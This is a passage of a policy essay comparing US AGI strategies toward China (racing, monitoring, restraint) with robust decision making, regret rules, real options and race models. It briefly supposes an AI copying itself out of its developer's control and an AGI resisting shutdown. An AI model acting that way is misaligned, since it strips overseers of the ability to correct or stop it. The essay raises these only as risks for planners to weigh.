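An older RAND technique, assumption-based planning, serves some of the same purposes without a computer. RAND developed it to help the US Army adjust its plans after the Cold War. Planners identify a plan's load-bearing assumptions, meaning those that would make the plan fail if they proved wrong, and then ask which of them could prove wrong during the plan's lifetime.

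A US policy of racing depends heavily on the assumption that China is racing. Much of the case for accepting higher costs and more accidents is that China might otherwise reach AGI first. The assumption could easily prove false, since public evidence fits fast-following better and Chinese leaders can change their minds. A racing policy also assumes that China has the means to win, that being first would bring a lasting advantage, and that faster American work would extend the US lead instead of giving China more to copy. Players in RAND's crisis exercise disagreed about the first two of these.

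Planners can respond to a doubtful assumption in three ways:

- **Signposts** are observable events or trends, chosen in advance, that show the assumption is failing. For "China is racing", one would be leading Chinese labs shifting their chips from training models to running products.
- **Hedging actions** are measures taken now to limit the loss if the assumption proves wrong. The US government could release money for a racing program in stages, or favor power plants that other industries could use.
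- **Shaping actions** make the assumption more likely to hold.

Shaping the assumption that China is racing would mean trying to make sure that China raced. No planner would propose that, but a loudly announced American race might have the same effect. Shaping makes more sense for the opposite assumption, "China isn't racing", which a policy of unilateral restraint relies on. The United States could try to keep that assumption true, for example through talks on mutual limits, and could hedge by preparing sites and power connections for large data centers without building the data centers themselves. The main signpost that the assumption was failing would be the Chinese state pooling scarce chips for one or two labs.

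Signposts are of little use unless officials have decided what to do when they appear. Popper distinguishes a truly adaptive plan, written in advance as a series of if-then statements, from the usual "Plan B" that officials improvise when events go badly. For a racing program, one such rule might be to hold the next stage of funding for a new review if Chinese labs cut back on training for two quarters in a row. The officials who launched the program would probably resist that review, which is a good reason to write the rule before the program starts.

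### Buying munitions for unknown wars

RAND has tried RDM on a defense problem that resembles the AI choice in that planners had to commit money before they knew what their adversaries would do. The Pentagon had to choose which precision weapons to buy, and Loeb (2005) found that the Pentagon predicted demand from a few specific war scenarios. So planners couldn't easily see how the cost and effectiveness of a stockpile would compare across other possible wars.

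In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) looked for a mix of air-launched weapons that would perform reasonably well across a wide range of threats and budgets. Their program generated many thousands of plausible 20-year series of military campaigns and used a fast model to assign weapons to targets. Simulating a series of campaigns instead of a single war let them study what happens when one conflict uses up weapons needed for the next.

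According to their report's contents, Lempert and colleagues tested a broad range of strategies, then developed more robust candidates and examined one, "Big+Deter-Mixed", in a moderate and an extreme scenario. They identified a robust strategy, but its success depended on the rules for replacing used weapons after each campaign as well as on the mix of weapons, so the report recommends paying attention to purchasing rules in addition to stockpile targets.

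The lesson may carry over to AI policy, where the rules for changing the budget after a surprise could matter as much as the budget itself. But the munitions study was a proof of concept, so it doesn't show that the Pentagon bought better weapons as a result. Munitions are also easier to model, because militaries have long experience of how many weapons it takes to destroy a target. Nobody has comparable experience of how many chips it takes to reach AGI.

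Many thousands of simulated campaigns can still leave out the war that actually happens, because the program can only combine features its designers thought to include. This objection is especially serious for AI. *Dark Speculation* argues that nobody can fully list the events that matter, and this applies to a set of simulated futures as much as to a list of probabilities.

RDM's developers have two partial answers. One is to search for counterexamples. In an early study of climate policy, Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes with a combination of taxes and technology subsidies in 1,611 futures. They concentrated on a handful of the model's 30 uncertain inputs and found the combination more robust. A program then searched the inputs they had neglected for futures that would overturn this conclusion and found no plausible ones. Such a search can catch overlooked factors only if they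 are already in the model.

The other answer is that a robust plan tends to "fail more gracefully", in Popper's words, than a plan designed for one expected future. This is plausible for surprises that strain a plan in the same ways as the tested futures did. Spare computing capacity and reserve funds would help in many unforeseen emergencies. But a plan tested only against different Chinese strategies might offer no protection against an American AI system that escaped its developer's control. Officials can reduce this danger, though not remove it, by asking outsiders with different worries to add to the list of uncertainties before the simulations begin.

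### Proposals for AI governance

Researchers have begun to recommend RDM for AI policy. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what to do when prevention fails. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind require stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain abilities, but each company applies its own triggers to one type of hazard at a time. These triggers don't cover, for example, a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology lab, or a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't yet improve itself.

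Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses. A government body would maintain a library of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might have to post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger was met.

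This would put the if-then part of RDM into practice, and it could reveal early on where US plans for AGI conflict. For example, an AI company might be planning to pause after a serious accident while the government was counting on it to speed up. Mengesha expects companies to resist, because firm triggers limit their freedom and most of the benefits go to others. Governments would have another reason to be reluctant, since publishing a plan for responding to a Chinese breakthrough would also inform Beijing. Restricting access to the plans, which Mengesha suggests as an option, would help with that but would reduce public scrutiny somewhat.

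Some AI safety researchers want to build an open-source model that think tanks could adapt to test their proposals in tens of thousands of futures. Sharing a model would make the work cheaper, but a mistake in it could mislead every group that used it.

No one appears to have published a completed quantitative RDM analysis of national AI strategy as of late 2026. The nearest quantitative work, *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), simulates a much smaller problem, in which an organization decides how much authority to give an AI system. The rule it tests reduces the AI's authority when its performance deteriorates and increases it when the evidence of its reliability improves. The simulations cover degraded, noisy, improving and reliable AI, which resembles an RDM stress test. But the rule works by updating probabilities as evidence comes in, and it does not address rival countries.

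Popper wrote in 2022 that no part of the US national security establishment had a complete system for supporting decisions in this way. Until someone builds one, officials can still fill in an XLRM table and look for load-bearing assumptions. This work takes a few weeks of discussion and requires no software.

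## Racing, monitoring and restraint compared by regret

Officials can compare the results of three American policies and three Chinese postures by hand. The table below shows a single score for each combination, covering security, prosperity, cost and accidents. Higher scores are better for the United States. The numbers are invented to show how the methods work and aren't estimates.

| US policy | China not pursuing | China fast-following | China racing |
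|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| Monitoring | 80 | 65 | 40 |
| Restraint | 90 | 50 | 10 |

Racing scores about the same in every column because it is expensive and offers some protection whatever China does. Restraint scores best if China has no AGI effort and very badly if China is racing. Monitoring scores best if China is a fast follower, because racing would give China more to copy and restraint would let it catch up. The scores assume that US policy doesn't change China's posture, which may well be wrong.

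Each policy is best in one column, so officials also need a rule for weighing the columns against each other.

### Choosing without probabilities

The most cautious rule is maximin, which means choosing the policy with the best worst case. The lowest score is 50 for racing, 40 for monitoring and 10 for restraint, so an official who follows maximin would race. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces the idea in statistics to Abraham Wald, who suggested in 1939 that statisticians without probabilities should minimize their largest possible risk. Wald later treated such problems as games against nature, in which the statistician acts as if nature wanted to do as much harm as possible. He granted that nature has no such aim, but thought the assumption "perhaps not unreasonable" for someone who can't know what nature will do.

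Maximin can let one bad future determine which policy is chosen. Suppose officials add a column for a future in which a developer in some third country causes an AI disaster that the United States can't prevent. Racing and monitoring each score 5 in that column, and restraint scores 6. Maximin now favors restraint because of a one-point difference in a future where the choice of policy hardly matters. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives this weakness as a reason for planners to use regret instead.

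Leonard Savage proposed comparing options by regret in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), a review of Abraham Wald's work. An option's regret is the gap between its score and the best score possible in the same scenario. If China isn't pursuing AGI, for example, restraint is the best policy and scores 90, while racing scores 60, so racing has a regret of 30.

| US policy | China not pursuing | China fast-following | China racing | Largest regret |
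|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 30 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Monitoring | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Restraint | 0 | 15 | 40 | 40 |

Under the minimax regret rule, officials choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is monitoring. The third-country disaster wouldn't change this, because no policy has a regret above 1 in that column. Regret in this sense doesn't depend on hindsight, since Washington could race needlessly and never learn that it had. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) calls the quantity "loss" instead, on the grounds that "regret" sounds emotional and might suggest that people always find out they were wrong.

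Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely futures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average cost was 0.329 under minimax regret and 0.343 under the worst-case rule. Nobody knows whether this small advantage would carry over to AI policy, where the costs aren't random.

A more serious weakness is that neither rule's result depends on fast following, the posture that best fits the public evidence. If officials delete that column, maximin still favors racing and minimax regret still favors monitoring, because every policy's lowest score and largest regret are in the other two columns. Anderson and Zachary warn that planners who use minimax rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities often rely instead on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

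### Setting a floor

Officials can also set a minimum score and reject any policy that might fall below it. This is a form of satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting a good enough option instead of searching for the best. Racing and monitoring both pass if the minimum is 40, but only racing passes if it is 45. Nobody could measure the results of AI policy finely enough to tell 40 from 45, so the minimum should represent something officials can recognize, such as keeping a nuclear deterrent that China couldn't disable.

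In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) prefer to judge options against a fixed minimum outcome rather than by regret when the decision could end in catastrophe. RAND's 2003 book on robust decision making had defended regret partly by arguing that leaders want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that a runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

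The same could happen with AI. If all three US policies scored below 10 when China was racing, none would have much regret in that column, and an official who looked only at regret could miss that the United States had no acceptable plan. A floor would show this clearly, and the sensible response would be to design a fourth policy.

RDM analysts often combine the two ideas by counting the futures in which a policy's regret stays within some limit. With a limit of 10, monitoring passes in all three futures, racing in two and restraint in one.

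### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on *p*

Officials who are willing to use probabilities can compare expected values, meaning average scores weighted by how likely each future is. To keep the math simple, leave out fast-following for now. As before, *p* is the probability that China is racing, so 1 − *p* is now the probability that it isn't pursuing AGI. The expected scores are:

- Racing: 60(1 − *p*) + 50*p* = 60 − 10*p*
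- Monitoring: 80(1 − *p*) + 40*p* = 80 − 40*p*
- Restraint: 90(1 − *p*) + 10*p* = 90 − 80*p*

Monitoring beats restraint when 80 − 40*p* is greater than 90 − 80*p*, which happens when *p* is above 0.25. It beats racing when 80 − 40*p* is greater than 60 − 10*p*, which happens when *p* is below about 0.67. Between those values, monitoring is the best of the three.

Suppose one official puts *p* at 30 percent and another puts it at 60 percent. If racing and restraint were the only options, they would give opposite advice, because racing is the better choice only when *p* is above 30/(30 + 40), or about 43 percent. (This is the earlier formula *W*/(*W* + *L*), with the regrets of 30 and 40 as the two losses.) Once monitoring is available, both should choose it. At 30 percent it scores 68, against 66 for restraint, and at 60 percent it scores 56, against 54 for racing. The officials no longer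 need to settle their argument about China before setting a policy, although a small change in the scores could reverse these two-point leads.

Officials with more extreme views would still disagree. Those who see a 10 percent chance that China is pursuing AGI would prefer restraint (with a score of 82) to monitoring (76). Those who see a 90 percent chance would prefer racing (51) to monitoring (44).

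When fast-following is included again, monitoring is the best choice on these scores for anyone who thinks China is more likely than not to be fast-following, however they divide the remaining probability between the other two postures. Even if they assign all of it to a Chinese race, monitoring stays slightly ahead. Two people who disagree about whether China might be racing could therefore support the same policy, as long as both think it is probably fast-following.

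Restraint is best for 25 percent of the range of possible values of *p*, monitoring for 42 percent and racing for 33 percent. Ranking the policies by these shares can mislead because similar policies split their share, which Mogensen and Thorstad compare to vote splitting between similar candidates when each voter chooses only one. Suppose officials add a second version of monitoring that scores 81 if China isn't pursuing AGI and 39 if it is racing. The two versions now get about 26 and 17 percent, and racing comes first with 33 percent, although its scores haven't changed. Counting the policies that clear a fixed floor avoids this problem, because both versions of monitoring can pass.

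### How much the result depends on the scores

Monitoring does well here largely because its invented scores are not far below the best in any column. Small changes to the table can greatly strengthen or eliminate the case for monitoring.

If haste makes accidents more likely, as Miles Brundage warns, racing should score lower in every column, including the one where China is racing too. Subtracting five points from each score would raise the value of *p* at which racing becomes the best choice from 67 to 83 percent. Subtracting ten would leave racing with 50, 45 and 40. Monitoring would then do at least as well in every column, so no estimate of *p* could make racing the better choice, and the case for racing would depend on how dangerous haste is rather than on China's intentions.

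Monitoring scores 40 when China is racing, on the assumption that the United States could notice the race and speed up in time. This score is the one most likely to count against monitoring, because it might be much lower if the United States reacted too slowly. Under minimax regret, officials would still choose monitoring as long as the score stayed above 20. At 20, monitoring's largest regret would be 30, the same as racing's.

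Monitoring is harder to justify by expected value. Suppose the score were 22 and China were either racing or not pursuing AGI. Monitoring would then beat restraint only if *p* were above 45 percent and beat racing only if *p* were below 42 percent, so it could never beat both. Minimax regret would still favor monitoring, with a largest regret of 28. Officials following that rule would therefore choose a policy that does not have the highest expected value at any *p*. Anderson and Zachary constructed a similar case to rebut the common belief that a minimax rule is roughly the same as treating all scenarios as equally likely.

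This objection isn't decisive, because with *p* near 43 percent, monitoring would trail the other two policies by less than a point and would still protect against the largest mistakes. But officials who chose it should know that its advantage is this protection, and that it isn't the policy most likely to turn out best.

### When a rejected policy changes the choice

A stranger flaw of minimax regret is that adding a policy can change the regret of the others. Suppose someone proposes that the United States shut down its frontier AI programs and sell China all the chips it wants. The proposal scores 130 if China isn't pursuing AGI, 40 if it is fast-following and −20 if it is racing. The best score if China isn't pursuing AGI rises from 90 to 130, so every other policy has 40 more points of regret in that case.

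| US policy | China not pursuing | China fast-following | China racing | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 70 | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Monitoring | 50 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Restraint | 40 | 15 | 40 | 40 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 25 | 70 | 70 |

Minimax regret now favors restraint, which is odd for two reasons. Considering the shutdown would switch officials' choice from monitoring to restraint, even though they would reject the shutdown itself. And if they used the same rule to compare restraint with any one of the other three policies alone, they would choose the other policy.

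This result violates a principle that decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Adding an option may lead someone to choose that option, but it shouldn't change how they choose among the others. Choosing by expected value satisfies the principle. If *p* were 30 percent, for instance, an official using expected value would switch from monitoring to the shutdown itself, but no official using it would switch from monitoring to restraint. Savage, passing on an objection by the statistician Herman Chernoff, compares the flaw to the behavior of a customer who decides to buy duck instead of chicken after hearing that the butcher also has geese.

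The flaw also lets people manipulate the result. Anderson and Zachary prove that adding a suitable decoy can make any option the minimax-regret choice, provided that option is the sole best in at least one scenario. Every policy in the original table meets that condition. For example, a supporter of racing could propose an emergency wartime program that scores 40, 30 and 80. Monitoring's largest regret would rise to 40 while racing's stayed at 30, so racing would become the minimax-regret choice.

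The problem matters in practice because Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret each year to help decide which parts of the electricity network to reinforce. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms could exploit the rule when a planner uses it to choose between their projects. American agencies that submit options to the White House would have similar opportunities.

Savage offered two defenses. The first was that the rule was meant as a rough guide for people who couldn't say what "best" meant because they had no usable probabilities, and nobody claimed it found the best option. He also argued that the behavior makes sense for a group. A banquet committee about to order chicken might learn that goose is available and compromise on duck, because the members who would love goose would now give up more by having chicken.

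The committee is a good description of Washington, with each column representing a faction certain of one Chinese posture. Before the shutdown proposal, the faction that thinks China isn't pursuing AGI had only 10 points of regret under monitoring. Afterward it has 50, and it can reasonably ask for a compromise closer to its view. But this defense makes the danger of manipulation worse, since any faction could improve its position by inventing an extravagant proposal.

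Other defenders accept a weaker principle. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses one under which an option that is never strictly the best in any future cannot change the choice among the others. Minimax regret satisfies this principle. Officials can also use it to test a possible decoy by checking whether the option's best score is believable. If the shutdown would really score 115 rather than 130 when China isn't pursuing AGI, minimax regret would still favor monitoring.

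No method completely fixes the flaw while still using regret and avoiding probabilities. Anderson and Zachary show that with three or more options, any rule that minimizes a continuous function of the regrets and respects the independence principle is equivalent to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities. They suggest comparing each policy with the median option in each scenario instead of the best one, which reduces the influence of extreme decoys. With that change, monitoring ranks first both before and after the shutdown proposal. A fixed floor avoids the flaw entirely. With a floor of 40, racing and monitoring pass whether or not anyone proposes a shutdown.

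Savage eventually lost faith in the rule, and the preface to the 1972 edition lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. That is a good reason for officials not to rely on minimax regret alone. They can still use it to see how much they might lose under each policy if they are wrong about China, as long as they agree on a list of realistic policies before anyone calculates the regrets.

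### Lessons from a polluted lake

In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) compared ways of making decisions, using a computer model of a community that wants to release pollution into a lake. Above some unknown pollution level, the lake suddenly becomes overloaded with nutrients and may never recover. They tested maximizing expected utility, following the precautionary principle, and three robust approaches: giving up some performance to depend less on assumptions, doing acceptably across a wide range of futures, and keeping options open.

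The three robust approaches pointed to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins concluded that these approaches keep the spirit of the precautionary principle while fixing some of its shortcomings, and that robust strategies may be better than optimal ones when uncertainty is deep enough and the options are rich enough. This agreement is encouraging for officials who can't decide which definition of robustness to use, but it may not hold for AI. In the table of US policies, maximin and minimax regret gave different answers, and raising the floor by five points eliminated monitoring. The lake in their study also differs from a foreign government, which might respond to what the United States says or plans.

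Their condition about a rich range of options applies to the US choice. If monitoring were not an option, minimax regret would favor racing, with a maximum regret of 30, over restraint, with 40, and the officials who put *p* at 30 and 60 percent would not agree on a policy. Finding a workable middle policy may therefore do more good than refining the rule for choosing.

*Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support* (Lempert and Turner, 2020) later applied the lake model to disputes in which the parties disagree about what the problem is as well as how to solve it. A single score for each US policy hides that kind of disagreement. An official who mainly fears losing to China would fill in the table differently from one who mainly fears an uncontrollable AI system, even if they agreed about everything Beijing was doing. Each could make a table, and they could compare the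 regrets. If monitoring had low regret in both tables, they could both support it. Otherwise, learning more about China might do little to bring them closer to agreement.

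## Option value: when to commit and when to wait

In the tables of scores and regrets, officials choose US policy only once. In practice, they can commit to part of a program now and decide on the rest later, when they may know more about China. Monitoring does well only if the United States can still speed up after discovering that China is racing to build AGI.

In economics, a real option is the ability to take a costly step later without any obligation to do so. The name comes from finance, where a call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The owner gains by buying the share if its price rises, and loses only what the option cost if the price falls. Similarly, a government with land, permits and a power connection for a large data center can build it if AGI starts to look close, and otherwise loses only the cost of preparing the site.

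### What waiting is worth

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) gives a simple example. A company can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the factory's expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now brings an expected profit of $300. Under the standard rule taught in business schools, the company should build now.

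If the company instead waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit is $386. If the price rises, waiting costs the company about $27, because the lost year of sales outweighs the benefit of paying the $800 later. If the price falls, waiting avoids a $200 loss. The chance to decide next year is therefore worth $86.

This value exists only because the company can't get its $800 back and will learn something useful during the year. If it could resell the factory for what it paid, it could build now and sell if the price fell. Waiting also means losing sales. If the factory cost less than $642, those lost sales would outweigh the risk of a bad investment, and the company should build immediately.

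### Irreversible acts and the chance to learn

Economists had reached a similar conclusion about wilderness. A government that leaves a valley alone can still flood it later, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in separate work the same year, showed that an irreversible act has an extra drawback when people might learn more by waiting, because they lose the chance to use what they learn. This is true even for people who aren't averse to risk.

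Environmental economists use the term quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In AI, the clearest example of such a commitment may be publishing a powerful model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because the developer can't take them back once other people have copied them.

*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes quasi-option value, which is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait, from the figure used in finance, which is the net value of waiting. The $86 in the factory example is the net value. If the company had to commit today to building next year, whatever happened to the price, its expected profit would be $273. Seeing the new price first raises this to $386, so the learning is worth about $114. Subtracting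 the $27 cost of delay leaves $86, after rounding. An official who argued for postponing an AGI program by citing only what the government might learn would be making the same mistake as someone who quoted the $114, because both ignore what is lost by waiting.

The 1974 result is most reliable for all-or-nothing choices. When a government can choose how much to invest, expecting to learn more later isn't always a reason to start smaller.

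### Options inside an AI program

An AGI program could include options to wait, expand, pause or abandon. The US government would use an option to wait by holding back money for a giant computing campus until it saw whether China was pooling its chips. An option to expand might mean building one data hall on a site with enough land and power for ten. A developer would keep an option to pause by saving the state of a training run and retaining its staff, so that it could restart without losing the work. An option to abandon would let the government end the program and recover part of its value, for instance by selling the computing time to hospitals and businesses.

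Waiting to abandon a program also has option value. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, point out that the analysis of when to start a project also applies to scrapping one. Scrapping is hard to undo, so it may make sense to keep a disappointing project for a while in case it recovers. The managers of a failing program can therefore make a reasonable case for another year of funding, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they are right.

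A flexible plan is a real option only if it includes a credible right to act, a limited loss and a meaningful decision later on, according to earlier research cited in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI. For example, the United States couldn't keep a promise to "speed up if China does" if it had no spare electricity when the time came. Likewise, an option to stop is worth little if nobody in government would be willing to use it.

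### A threshold for committing

McDonald and Siegel also worked out how good a project should look before an investor commits to it, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the result widely known in a 1994 book. Let *I* be the cost of the project, which the investor can't recover, and *V* what the finished project would be worth today. *V* changes unpredictably from year to year, and the investor can wait as long as they like. The simple rule is to invest as soon as *V* exceeds *I*. The better rule is to wait until *V* reaches a higher value, V*, given by

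V*/I = b/(b − 1)

where

b = 1/2 − (r − d)/s² + √[((r − d)/s² − 1/2)² + 2r/s²].

Here *r* is the yearly interest rate on a safe investment. The volatility, *s*, is the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in the project's value, *V*. The cost of waiting, *d*, is the yearly return, as a share of *V*, that the owner of a finished project receives and someone still waiting misses. If *V* rises by 1 percent, the option's value rises by about *b* percent.

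With an interest rate of 4 percent, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Cost of waiting (*d*) | Volatility (*s*) | *b* | V*/I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.37 | 3.7 |
| 0.12 | 0.2 | 5.37 | 1.2 |
| 0.12 | 0.4 | 2.22 | 1.8 |
| 0.30 | 0.4 | 4.36 | 1.3 |

In the first row, the investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. Doubling the volatility raises the threshold to 3.7, because the investor gains more by seeing how things turn out. Pindyck uses this effect to explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them. Oil prices had fallen but become harder to predict, which made the right to drill later more valuable and drilling immediately less attractive.

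For AGI, *d* can represent a shrinking lead. Pindyck notes that *d* may reflect competitors entering a market or expanding in it. If China were catching up quickly, the United States would lose much of what it hoped to gain from being first by waiting a year. Raising *d* from 4 to 12 percent lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.2 when volatility is low. If *d* were zero, the investor would never commit, and if it were extremely high, the simple rule would be right.

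A rival might also take all of a project's value at once. McDonald and Siegel allow for this by letting that value drop suddenly to zero, as it might if another inventor brought out a better product. With the numbers in the first row, a 10 percent chance of this each year would lower the threshold from 2 to about 1.5.

The formula helps explain why people who agree that AGI is highly uncertain can draw opposite conclusions. Those who stress how little anyone knows about its value are arguing for a high *s*, which favors waiting, while those who stress China's progress are arguing for a high *d*, which favors acting now. Both can be right, in which case the answer depends on the sizes of the two effects.

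But nobody can measure either quantity for AGI, and a threshold of 1.8 calculated from guesses would be far too precise. The formula also assumes that the investor knows what the project is worth today and that this value never falls below zero, but an AGI that escaped human control could do much more harm than the loss of the money spent on it. Officials can therefore use the formula to see which way a change in the facts should push a decision, but not to set a date for starting a US program.

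### When waiting is also irreversible

The OECD warns that the costs of a policy and the loss of the benefits it would protect can both be irreversible, so the option value arguments that treat action as permanent and delay as harmless, as many do, are too simple.

A race to AGI might be impossible to call off. If a US program led Beijing to start its own, ending the American program wouldn't necessarily end the Chinese one. Companies and towns that depended on the American program would lobby to keep it, and China might already have stolen its most advanced models. But the US might also be unable to regain a lost lead, especially if the winner used AGI to improve its systems faster than anyone else could. If both are true, the US can't preserve its options by either racing or holding back.

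Pindyck's factory example shows how to compare the two losses. Suppose the market has room for only one producer. Building now would keep a competitor out, but a competitor might take the market permanently during a year of waiting. Waiting is still better if the chance of losing the market is below about 22 percent, because a 78 percent chance of $386 is worth roughly the $300 available from building now. Above 22 percent, the company should build, even though it may regret doing so if the price falls.

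The case for waiting therefore depends largely on whether a lost lead in AI would be permanent. If China overtook the United States for six months and American labs then caught up, the United States would have lost something by waiting but kept most of its ability to act later. If falling behind were irreversible, even a modest chance of it could justify moving early. Fast-following by Chinese labs is some evidence that followers can stay close behind today's models, but it may be weak evidence about AGI that speeds up its own development.

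### Adopting a technology that might be dangerous

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a new technology that raises productivity in many sectors but might also cause damage. In its model, society learns about that risk over time, and the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually starting slowly and speeding up.

They also find that faster technological growth can be a reason to adopt more slowly if the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. A more capable system would do more harm if it went wrong, so there is more to gain from learning about the risks before adopting it. Rapid progress in AI therefore isn't automatically a reason for the United States to rush the technology into use.

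The case for delay weakens if people learn about harms mainly by using the technology. A country that kept AI out of its hospitals until it understood the risks might never discover which ones mattered. Faster adoption could then be the more cautious choice, provided hospitals could stop using a system when problems appeared. This argument is much weaker for an AGI that might resist being switched off.

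*Pilot Early, Commit Late* proposes that companies pilot AI as a compromise between deploying it immediately and waiting. Immediate deployment brings benefits sooner but commits a company to a system that may soon be out of date, while waiting keeps it flexible but builds no skills. A pilot costs money, but the company learns how AI works in its own organization and can still decide later whether to deploy it widely. The US government could similarly try advanced AI in a few agencies before depending on it. However, small trials would reveal little about dangers that appear only in much more capable systems.

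Uncertainty about what AI will be able to do can also make investors more careful. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, has an option to simulate uncertainty about how much automation a given amount of computing power will produce. In these simulations, that uncertainty can reduce investment in AI. Like the adoption model, *GATE* assumes the decision is made by a single planner, who doesn't have to worry that someone else will move first.

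### How rivals erode the value of waiting

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. If moving first brings a large advantage, each firm wants to move just before the other, which makes the first move earlier until the leader does no better than the follower. Economists call this pre-emption. Both firms would have gained from waiting, but neither can trust the other to wait. But if the advantage is small enough, both firms can adopt late without either having a reason to go first.

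In research races, rivalry can even make firms wait longer. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) models two firms that could each start a project to win the same patent. The patent's value changes unpredictably and the time of discovery is random, so the firm that starts first might still lose. Sometimes one firm starts early to pre-empt the other. But for some values of the model's inputs, both firms wait longer than a single firm would, because starting could prompt the rival to respond quickly and set off a race.

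This is encouraging for anyone who hopes the United States and China might both hold back. But the firms in the model can see each other's investments, whereas a government might start an AGI program in secret. Fear that this had already happened might lead its rival to start one too.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) concludes that the prospect of a worse disaster doesn't make either of two competing AGI developers more willing to wait. In its model, the first to deploy AGI takes most or all of the prize, but both suffer the same disaster if the system is unsafe. Because that loss is the same for the leader and the follower, it cancels out when a developer compares leading with following.

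Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose deployment costs 1 unit, the chance that the AGI is safe is 80 percent, a disaster would cost each side 10 units and the winner takes everything. A developer prefers leading to following once the prize exceeds 1/0.8, or 1.25 units. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the prize exceeds

(1 + 0.2 × 10)/0.8 = 3.75 units.

Between these values, each developer would deploy to avoid coming second, despite expecting a loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the disaster did ten times as much damage, the upper limit would rise to 26.25 units and the lower one would stay at 1.25.

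The result depends on Tan's assumption that if a developer holds back, its rival deploys an equally dangerous system at the same moment, so waiting protects nobody. If both sides were willing to wait, they could use the time to make AGI safer, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan accepts that a leader could return to an ordinary cost-benefit comparison if it could confirm that its rival was far from deploying AGI. The American lead could therefore preserve the value of waiting, but only for as long as the lead lasted, which might be a few months. Sharing the prize would also help. In the example, if the follower received a quarter of it, the point at which each side would rush to deploy would double to 2.5 units.

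*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race that greater danger can slow. Two firms keep advancing a technology, and each advance risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other will stop too. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither pushes the technology past a certain point, and that point comes sooner when the technology is more dangerous. But both may keep going until disaster strikes if each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, or if each thinks its rival is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop.

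In Tan's model, developers face a rival who will deploy if they don't, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm can stop and its rival can then stop too. Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to the present situation if AGI requires years of visible work, and Tan's is closer if AGI is near and easy to hide. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a firm that stops can never restart. Stopping might be less risky for the United States if it could resume work after discovering that China had continued.

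Doubt about whether superintelligence can be built can also favor waiting. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries deciding whether to stop work on it and finds that certainty about whether it can be built encourages racing. Moderate uncertainty makes a mutual pause sensible in more situations, because neither country can be sure that a sprint would succeed. A smaller advantage for the winner has a similar effect. In theory, then, the United States has the most reason to wait when being first brings a modest advantage and China's progress is visible, and that reason is weakest if the winner takes everything and a breakthrough could come without warning.

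### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project was a hedge against a rival's program that turned out to be far smaller than feared. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible and suggesting that Germany was interested in uranium. The US Army took charge of building a bomb in 1942. That year, German officials decided against an industrial-scale effort, but the Allies didn't know this. The American project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak.

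Starting the Manhattan Project was a reasonable decision on the evidence available. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been disastrous. If the United States had waited for proof of a German program, it could easily have started too late to prevent that monopoly.

The Allies did not find proof that Germany had no atomic bomb until late in the war. In November 1944, Alsos, an Allied intelligence mission, found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building one. In April 1945, the mission found an experimental German reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction. Germany surrendered in May. The United States tested its first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

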